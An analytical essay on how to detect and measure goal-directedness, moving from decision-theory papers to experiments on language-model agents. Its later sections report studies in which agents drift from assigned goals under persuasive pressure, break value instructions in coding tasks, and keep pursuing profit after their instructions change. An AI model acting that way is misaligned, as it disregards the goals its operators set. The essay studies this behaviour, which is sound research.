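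The main weakness of the intentional stance is that past success in predicting something does not explain why the predictions should go on working. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raises this objection in a comment on the LessWrong essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* by jbkjr (2021). He is concerned with AI systems in situations nobody has yet observed. jbkjr replies that we can require a prediction to hold in new situations too, but accepts that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside.

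An observer who assumes that a desert ant carrying food wants to get into its nest can predict nearly everything it does. But if someone carries the ant to the nest entrance, it runs straight past. To predict that, the observer also has to know about the ant's home vector, its running estimate of the direction and distance to the nest.

### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows everything an agent would do in every situation. They call this complete record of behaviour the agent's policy, π. They explain it with two things that the observer can't see. One is a reward function, R, which gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The other is a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's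 good sense and all of its mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

p(R) = π.

Knowing an agent's policy π does not settle its goal. A planner could produce π whatever reward function it receives, and such a planner is compatible with π when paired with any reward function. Every goal therefore fits every possible way of behaving, as long as we are free to choose the planner.

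For example, all of these explanations fit the walker that goes east if it can and otherwise north:

| What the walker wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach column 10 | Sensibly |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores what it wants |
| To take exactly the steps it takes | It picks the step it likes best |
| To stay away from column 10 | It always picks what serves this worst |

Observers usually face milder ambiguities than this. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change what an agent should do, so an observer doesn't need to know which version is right. Two goals that lead to the same route on one ground may lead to different routes on another, as the goals of column 10 and the cell (10,5) do. But when the agent may also be irrational, watching it on more grounds may not help, because a strange enough planner can explain whatever it does there.

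The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write down an agent that wants nothing, or one that wants exactly what it does. These explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
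3. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only two minus signs. An agent that wants the opposite and always chooses badly is thus about as simple as the one we believe in.
4. The explanation we would accept for a person is probably more complicated, because it has to include that person's particular biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that the last step is a conjecture. They support it with the finding that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for things, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of someone's goals would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This is reasonable evidence about people, but the conjecture is much less convincing for the walker, because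 the sensible explanation of that behaviour is about as short as the other three.

The result also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to make the true explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would be unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

The main practical limitation of the proof is that it allows planners that hardly anyone would take seriously. It rules out learning goals from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, but it doesn't rule out learning them with further assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions of this kind, which they call "normative assumptions". Biologists can justify some of theirs by natural selection, since a colony whose foragers tried to avoid the nest would soon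 starve. We can't simply do the same for people. Armstrong and Mindermann say it is "certainly not the case" that our goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between Dennett's two stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" by the goal it tries to reach. They start with even odds and then use

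P(agent given the path) = G ÷ (G + D).

Here G is the probability of the path averaged over all the agents considered, and D is its probability averaged over all the devices.

To test the formula, they moved a triangle around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons and usually takes a step on a shortest route to it. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. Six kinds of thing can be in front and there are four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations and 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, different devices. The odds in this table follow from the probabilities that Orseau and his co-authors report:

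| Path | Better described as | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route to a balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because its balloon was hard to reach and there were more steps to judge by. This agrees with Simon that a winding path can have a clear direction behind it. But the calculation requires a complete map of the maze to find the best step from each place. An observer who can see the pebbles has this kind of information, but Simon's friend, who saw only the path, could not do the calculation.

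The result depends as much on the list of possible goals as on the map. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The calculation strongly favoured an agent if it allowed agents to change goals, but favoured a device if it did not. An agent heading for a spot without a balloon might well also look like a device, because none of the four goals would fit.

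A more general version compares all possible programs, which avoids choosing a short list. But some of the "devices" are then programs that work out what an agent would do and do it, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the program by at most a fixed amount, however long the path. Orseau and his colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, which reduces the problem.

The test's biggest weakness is that it considers only what the system actually did. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The test might classify the rock as an agent because it is perfectly suited to stopping the water. They also point out that a system with only two possible actions is hard to test, because any description of its behaviour is already short.

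### Acting differently in a different world

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

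Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

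| Chance of moving the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Right |

By this definition, a mouse that learns to make the better choice each time is an agent, but a mouse that always goes to the right is not, even though nobody could tell them apart under the original conditions.

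The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes being on the right by making the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then no longer responds to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure that works out which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice after each change. This assumption supplies some of what Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't. A perverse mouse that always chose the worse direction would adapt just as reliably. The experiment shows that the mouse's choices depend on the cheese, but we can conclude that the mouse wants the cheese only if we assume it makes the best choice.

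The definition is stricter than the ordinary idea of having a goal. The walker that goes east if it can and otherwise north will reach column 10 past many different arrangements of pebbles. But if its "east" step began to carry it west, it would keep taking that step and walk away forever. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. But they count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

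Ants are harder to classify. They learn new routes, so part of their policy adapts, but the ants on stilts may not have needed such learning to judge the distance correctly again. One could treat the ant and the natural selection that shaped it as one system, as with the thermostat and its designers, though no one could test this on a single ant.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition for AI systems by proposing a standard of "functional agency". Among other things, a system must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This brings back some of the internal mechanisms that Pengi and Toast were meant to do without. A system could meet Kenton's condition by learning new habits, without representing any outcomes.

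### A measure of goal-directedness

Two researchers who worked on *Discovering Agents* later helped to develop an alternative that gives a number instead of a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces this measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It follows Dennett and is based on how well a goal predicts behaviour. Like the other three formal papers, this one does not cite Simon.

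To calculate MEG, one chooses a possible goal and expresses it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success an agent could have, one then finds the most random behaviour that achieves that level. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. In a single decision, such behaviour has a simple form. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β says how strongly the agent favours better options. MEG is then

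the largest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [log p(choice) − log(1/n)],

where p(choice) is the probability that this model gives to what the agent actually did, n is the number of options it had, and the sum covers all its decisions. The second term is what one would get by guessing at random.

Suppose that a mouse on an ordinary floor can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so, using natural logarithms,

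MEG = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and his co-authors accept the high score for running away because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they describe a version of the measure that would give that mouse a negative score.

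The path on the grid shows how much the score depends on knowing the obstacles. If we treat each step as a separate decision and east as the goal, an observer who sees the pebbles gives the path a score of 6.9. The five forced steps add nothing to that score, because the walker had only one option at each. An observer who assumes bare ground gives the same path a score of 0.85.

MacDermott and his co-authors tried the measure on a small simulated world with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards zero. They also made the goal easier by enlarging the area that counted as success from one square to four, and the score for the best possible behaviour went from 37.8 to 21.4, then 16.8, then 18.9. Apart from the small rise at the end, the score fell as the goal got easier. Reaching an easy goal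 is weaker evidence of purpose because many aimless agents would reach it too. Similarly, an ant that finds a small hole in a salt pan gives better evidence of a goal than one that reaches the far side.

A further test used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. An agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for goal-directedness when measured against the goal its designers had given it, but about 26 against the goal the network found. How goal-directed an agent appears therefore depends heavily on which goals the observer considers.

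MacDermott and his co-authors acknowledge this weakness. If we allow an agent's own actions to count as its goal, any agent that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, because its actions always match that goal. If we leave its real goal out of the goals we test, its score may be misleadingly low. They therefore say that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, and does not prove that the agent has none.

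MacDermott and colleagues also have reservations about Kenton's approach, because it requires someone to decide which facts about a system are fixed mechanisms and which are ordinary events. The same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on that choice. MEG doesn't have this problem, but it measures behaviour only in the conditions where the agent was observed. The walker with a stored list would get the same 6.9 as the walker that follows the rule. Changing the ground, as in Kenton's method, would tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by measuring MEG after deliberately changing the environment.

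### Where the agent ends

All of these methods require the observer to decide what belongs to the agent, and this decision can greatly affect the result. In the case of the walker with the stored list, if the list is part of the walker, then the walker chose each of its steps. But if the list is part of the surroundings, as Simon suggests for human memory, one can describe the walker as a simple machine that follows the list. Under that description it has no choices to make, and its MEG score falls from 6.9 to zero, even though the walker and its path are the same.

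*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether something is an agent always depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices the observer makes. One of these choices is where to draw the agent's boundary, and the paper argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. It describes the choices as arbitrary and leaves a precise mathematical account of reference frames to later work. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted a milder form of the idea. If an experimenter leaves the cheese out of the list of variables, their procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

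*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that genuine agency arises only in the highest. This would give an observer something to look for inside the system, but the observer would first have to decide where the system ends.

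The objection is too strong in any case, because a fact can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A ship's speed depends on whether we measure it against the water or the seabed, but either measurement can be wrong. Some choices of boundary also lead to false predictions. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the rewards to guide those choices. We can correctly describe the program as two agents or, in less detail, as one. But someone who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the program is not trying to influence its surroundings. So there may be several good places to draw the boundary, but it doesn't follow that every place is equally good.

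Biology may offer a boundary that does not depend on an observer. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, base their theory on the fact that living things constantly rebuild the structures that keep them going. They call this autonomy and distinguish it from goal-directedness, which is activity biased towards staying viable. An organism with agency also anticipates what is coming and adjusts its dealings with its environment accordingly. On this account, an ant differs from a pebble because it maintains itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their practical tests for these properties as provisional, and worker ants would be a difficult case. A worker that carries food home across a hot salt pan risks her life to feed the colony, so one has to decide whether to judge viability for the ant or for the colony.

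We can also do without a boundary between agent and environment. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alex Flint proposed in 2020 that we look for optimising systems, parts of the universe that move predictably towards a small set of states. The ant and the beach together could be one such system, since it nearly always ends up with the ant in its nest. This fits the intermediate view. Kenton and colleagues object that the proposal leaves open which part is the agent and which is the environment. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict where the ant will finish, but nobody could have designed the experiments with stilts without first deciding what counted as the agent and what counted as the environment.

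## Tests on language-model agents

Deciding where an agent ends is a practical problem for anyone who tests a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model only produces text, so engineers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, software that supplies instructions, tools and memory and carries out the actions the model chooses. They can move a model from one harness to another, whereas an ant's legs and memory are part of the ant.

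### One model in two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory.

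The harnesses ran the same model on the same games but differed in how much of its earlier work the model could use when choosing its next action. Astra produces private reasoning before it acts. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but not this reasoning. The adapter preserves the reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores, but the foundation's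 results for Astra point the same way:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the adapter. The effect of effort therefore depends on the harness, just as pebbles on the grid produced turns only for a walker heading east. This is partly because scores with the adapter are already near 100, which leaves little room for improvement.

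The choice of model also matters a great deal. With the Standard harness, Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with Astra's 99.9, mixing up a change of model with a change of harness.

If the agent is the model alone, the harness is part of its surroundings, which then account for the 37-point difference. If the agent includes the harness, the foundation tested two different agents on the same games, and the difference lies within them. Both descriptions are reasonable. The first fits the fact that an engineer can change the harness without changing the model, as someone can rake a beach without touching the ant. The second fits the fact that the discarded reasoning was what the model had worked out about the game so far, and OpenAI says it trains its models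 with that reasoning retained. An ant would also do badly if someone erased its home vector after every step, and few people would attribute that to its surroundings.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard harness score lets readers compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter score shows what a model can do with the setup its maker designed for it.

### Using the abilities one has

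A model may also fail to use its abilities when nothing in the harness prevents it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses what it can do towards a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, the model's abilities should produce 18, and it actually builds 17. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Unlike measures such as MEG, this one allows for ability, so a model with weak abilities still scores 1 if it uses them fully.

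The tests took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was 5 to 10 centimetres high, and measurements were typically off by about a tenth of the height. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. Other tasks were to plan two towers of nearly equal height, to build them while some actions went wrong at random, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Everitt and his co-authors tested each ability separately, then simulated how well a model would do if it made full use of them all.

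In tests run in spring 2025, most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 centimetres, at least 1.3 centimetres more than any block could be. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure again, but it built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

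The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all the tasks involved the same kind of blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure would take hundreds of tasks in many settings. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell short of what its abilities allowed. A low score may also reflect a competing goal from training, such as keeping answers short, which would discourage repeated measuring.

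### A grid with a useless key

The closest experiment to Simon's beach is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to reach a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with walls ranging from none to a full maze. On open grids, every move it made was on a shortest route. With a moderate number of walls, 89 per cent of its moves were, and in full mazes 67 per cent. Simon would expect this, since harder ground should reveal more of an agent's limits.

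The researchers then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading right, which would have failed on the rotated grids.

The model was less steady when there was a key on the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and co-authors suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

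They also looked for a map inside the model by training small networks, called probes, to work out what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were right about 70 per cent of the time and, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the grid the probes recovered. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a weak goal, much as the desert ants searched in the wrong places because of a distorted compass.

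The model also showed traces of a plan. Before it had reasoned about the grid, a probe could predict its first five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing. After the reasoning, the next move became easier to predict, but longer sequences became harder.

However, the fact that probes can read a map in the model's activity does not show that the model uses the map to decide what to do. When the researchers altered that activity one layer at a time, at the places where the probes read it, the model's choices did not change. The task was also easier than the ant's on Simon's beach, because the model could see the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues showed it the whole grid partly because the language models they had tried, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of it.

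### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents keep a goal over runs much longer than a grid walk. They call an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal "goal drift". They had an agent manage a simulated fund's investments and instructed it either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each group of stocks served one goal at the expense of the other. The agent then received news articles and emails with arguments for the goal it had not been given, but no orders to change.

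The main score, drift, measures how far this pressure lowers the share of the budget that the agent invests according to its goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. Arike and his co-authors tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini over 30 simulated quarters. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift away from profit ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 and drift away from low emissions from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one reduced the drift significantly in every case.

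In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the change in all 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all of the old ones.

The researchers tested three explanations for the drift. One was that the instructions were by then far back in the text. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single piece of text, most of the drift disappeared. Another explanation was that the model tends to continue any pattern in the record of its own behaviour. When they replaced its past replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of these sentences. Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because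 most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

The remaining explanation was that some models are better than others at reminding themselves of their original goal and reasoning about it. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each take over after the other had carried out the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less than when it continued from its own record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

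A language model receives the record of its actions as text, along with everything else it responds to. If models do tend to continue the patterns in that record, an agent's past behaviour becomes part of its surroundings, much as the squares Langton's ant coloured earlier become part of what it responds to.

### Another model's record

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With profit as the goal and a strongly worded instruction, the newer models barely drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, but GPT-4o mini still did.

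The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it continue the run for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini mostly drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the version of Gemini that reasons before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out.

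Some of this may come from misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully when the instructions did not say that its budget included the stocks it already held, but it recovered consistently when they did. Someone who saw only its investments could easily conclude that its goal was weak when the instructions were unclear.

The surroundings also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models recovered much better there than in the investment task. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments, but the runs also differed in length and in the values at stake.

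*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote software. An instruction favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and comments in the code argued for the other. The researchers also ran the test with the two values swapped. When the instruction favoured efficiency, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks, but it drifted much less when the instruction favoured security. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it.

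Differences in how persuasive the comments were cannot fully explain the drift, because GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 read comments from the same collections and drifted in opposite directions. The comments on one side may still have been more persuasive, since a legal notice about privacy is weightier than a colleague's tip about speed. Saebo and colleagues say that their code was small, their choices were somewhat contrived, and they tested only values related to safety.

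### Mirror or inner direction?

The two harnesses, the useless key and the inherited drift can all be read as evidence that an agent's behaviour mostly reflects its prompt, tools and training text. Engineers often work on this assumption. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the task as finding the "configuration of context" most likely to produce the desired behaviour. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) adopts the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are cultural technologies, which suggests looking for the source of their behaviour in what people have written. Everitt and his co-authors also ask whether language models are best understood as agents at all.

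Another reading is that tendencies which persist across settings show an internal direction. The best evidence for this comes from giving different models the same surroundings. When GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 received the same record from GPT-4o mini, one returned to the goal and the other drifted further. Similarly, the ants from three feeders took three different courses from the same release site. Willison (2026) reports a related result from Damon McMillan, who ran 9,649 experiments on 11 models with information in four formats and found that the choice of model had the biggest effect. But this does not show that the model always matters most, because changing a file's format alters the surroundings much less than discarding a model's reasoning does.

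Persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal. Menon and co-authors had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Profit may have become their goal, or they may have continued the pattern in the record, as the walker with a stored list continues its steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned first, it usually switched to pursuing low emissions.

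The agents' direction also came from a different source than the ant's. An ant builds its home vector by walking, but these agents received their goals as text, which an experimenter could change by editing a sentence. The model contributes a tendency to follow that sentence and some resistance to anything that conflicts with it. The drift towards privacy is better evidence of a direction from inside the model, because it went against the instruction. But GPT-5 mini hardly ever broke that instruction when the code contained no comments arguing for privacy. Its behaviour depended on both the tendency and the comments, as the intermediate view would predict.

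### Simon's ant and the language model

None of these experiments was designed to test Simon's hypothesis. Some writers on AI draw on his book without using the ant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* uses Simon's ideas to treat AI models as another means of processing information, alongside existing social arrangements. *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon* argues for studying such systems as designed things and being wary of loose comparisons with biology.

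*From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable*, an essay on LessWrong, explicitly compares the learning program to Simon's ant and the huge collection of texts it learns from to the beach. The program only guesses the next word and adjusts its numbers, over and over, but the model it builds is enormously complex because the texts are. The essay also compares people to ants. We walk through a complex world and write about it, and our writing becomes the beach for the machine.

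This is a good description of training. Kolmogorov complexity also gives some support to the essay's claim that the model is not quite as complex as its texts. Anyone with the texts, the training program and its random numbers could rebuild the model, so the model cannot be much more complex than the three combined.

But the parable fits the finished model less well. Simon's ant is as simple after crossing the beach as it was before. The learning program produces a model with a vast number of adjusted values, and this model, rather than the simple rule that produced it, then plays puzzle games or manages a fund. The essay therefore supports the claim that a simple procedure can produce complex behaviour, but not the claim that a language-model agent is simple. A commenter objects that the machine is itself a product of the outside world, and looks simple only because we chose to focus on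 it.

You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Ant on the Beach* treats the human user as the ant and the AI tool as the beach. Someone who describes a program in ordinary language and gets back sophisticated code may owe the sophistication to the tool rather than to their own expertise. This could well be true, but the parable cannot show it, because a writer could also cast the machine as the ant. Giving experts and beginners the same tool and comparing their programs would test it.

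### Training text as part of the beach

Simon would probably have counted what a model has learned as part of its environment. He treated human memory that way in his book, in a chapter subtitled "Memory as Environment for Thought". On that view, the model's attraction to the key comes from its environment, because the attraction reflects games that people have written about.

This confuses the surroundings that shaped an agent with the surroundings it acts in now. In a preface that *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon* quotes, Simon describes artificial systems as "molded, by goals or purposes, to the environment". Natural selection similarly moulded the desert ant's compass over many generations in the desert. But when a biologist releases an ant on a salt pan, the deserts its ancestors lived in affect its path only through what it inherited from them.

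Training text works in much the same way. During training, it is the learner's environment. Afterwards, it influences the agent through the model's internal values, which stay with the model from one task to the next. The prompt, the tools and the record of past actions are easier to treat as surroundings, because an experimenter can give the same ones to a different model, as Menon and co-authors did. If the agent looks up one of its training texts while it works, that text becomes part of its surroundings again.

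An experiment could find the source of the attraction to keys. Researchers could train two models in the same way, except that they would leave every game with a key out of one model's texts, and then put both models on the grid with the useless key. If only the model trained on such games went towards the key, its training text would be the cause. But both models would face the same grid and instructions, so anyone predicting their next moves would still have to treat the attraction as a difference between the agents.
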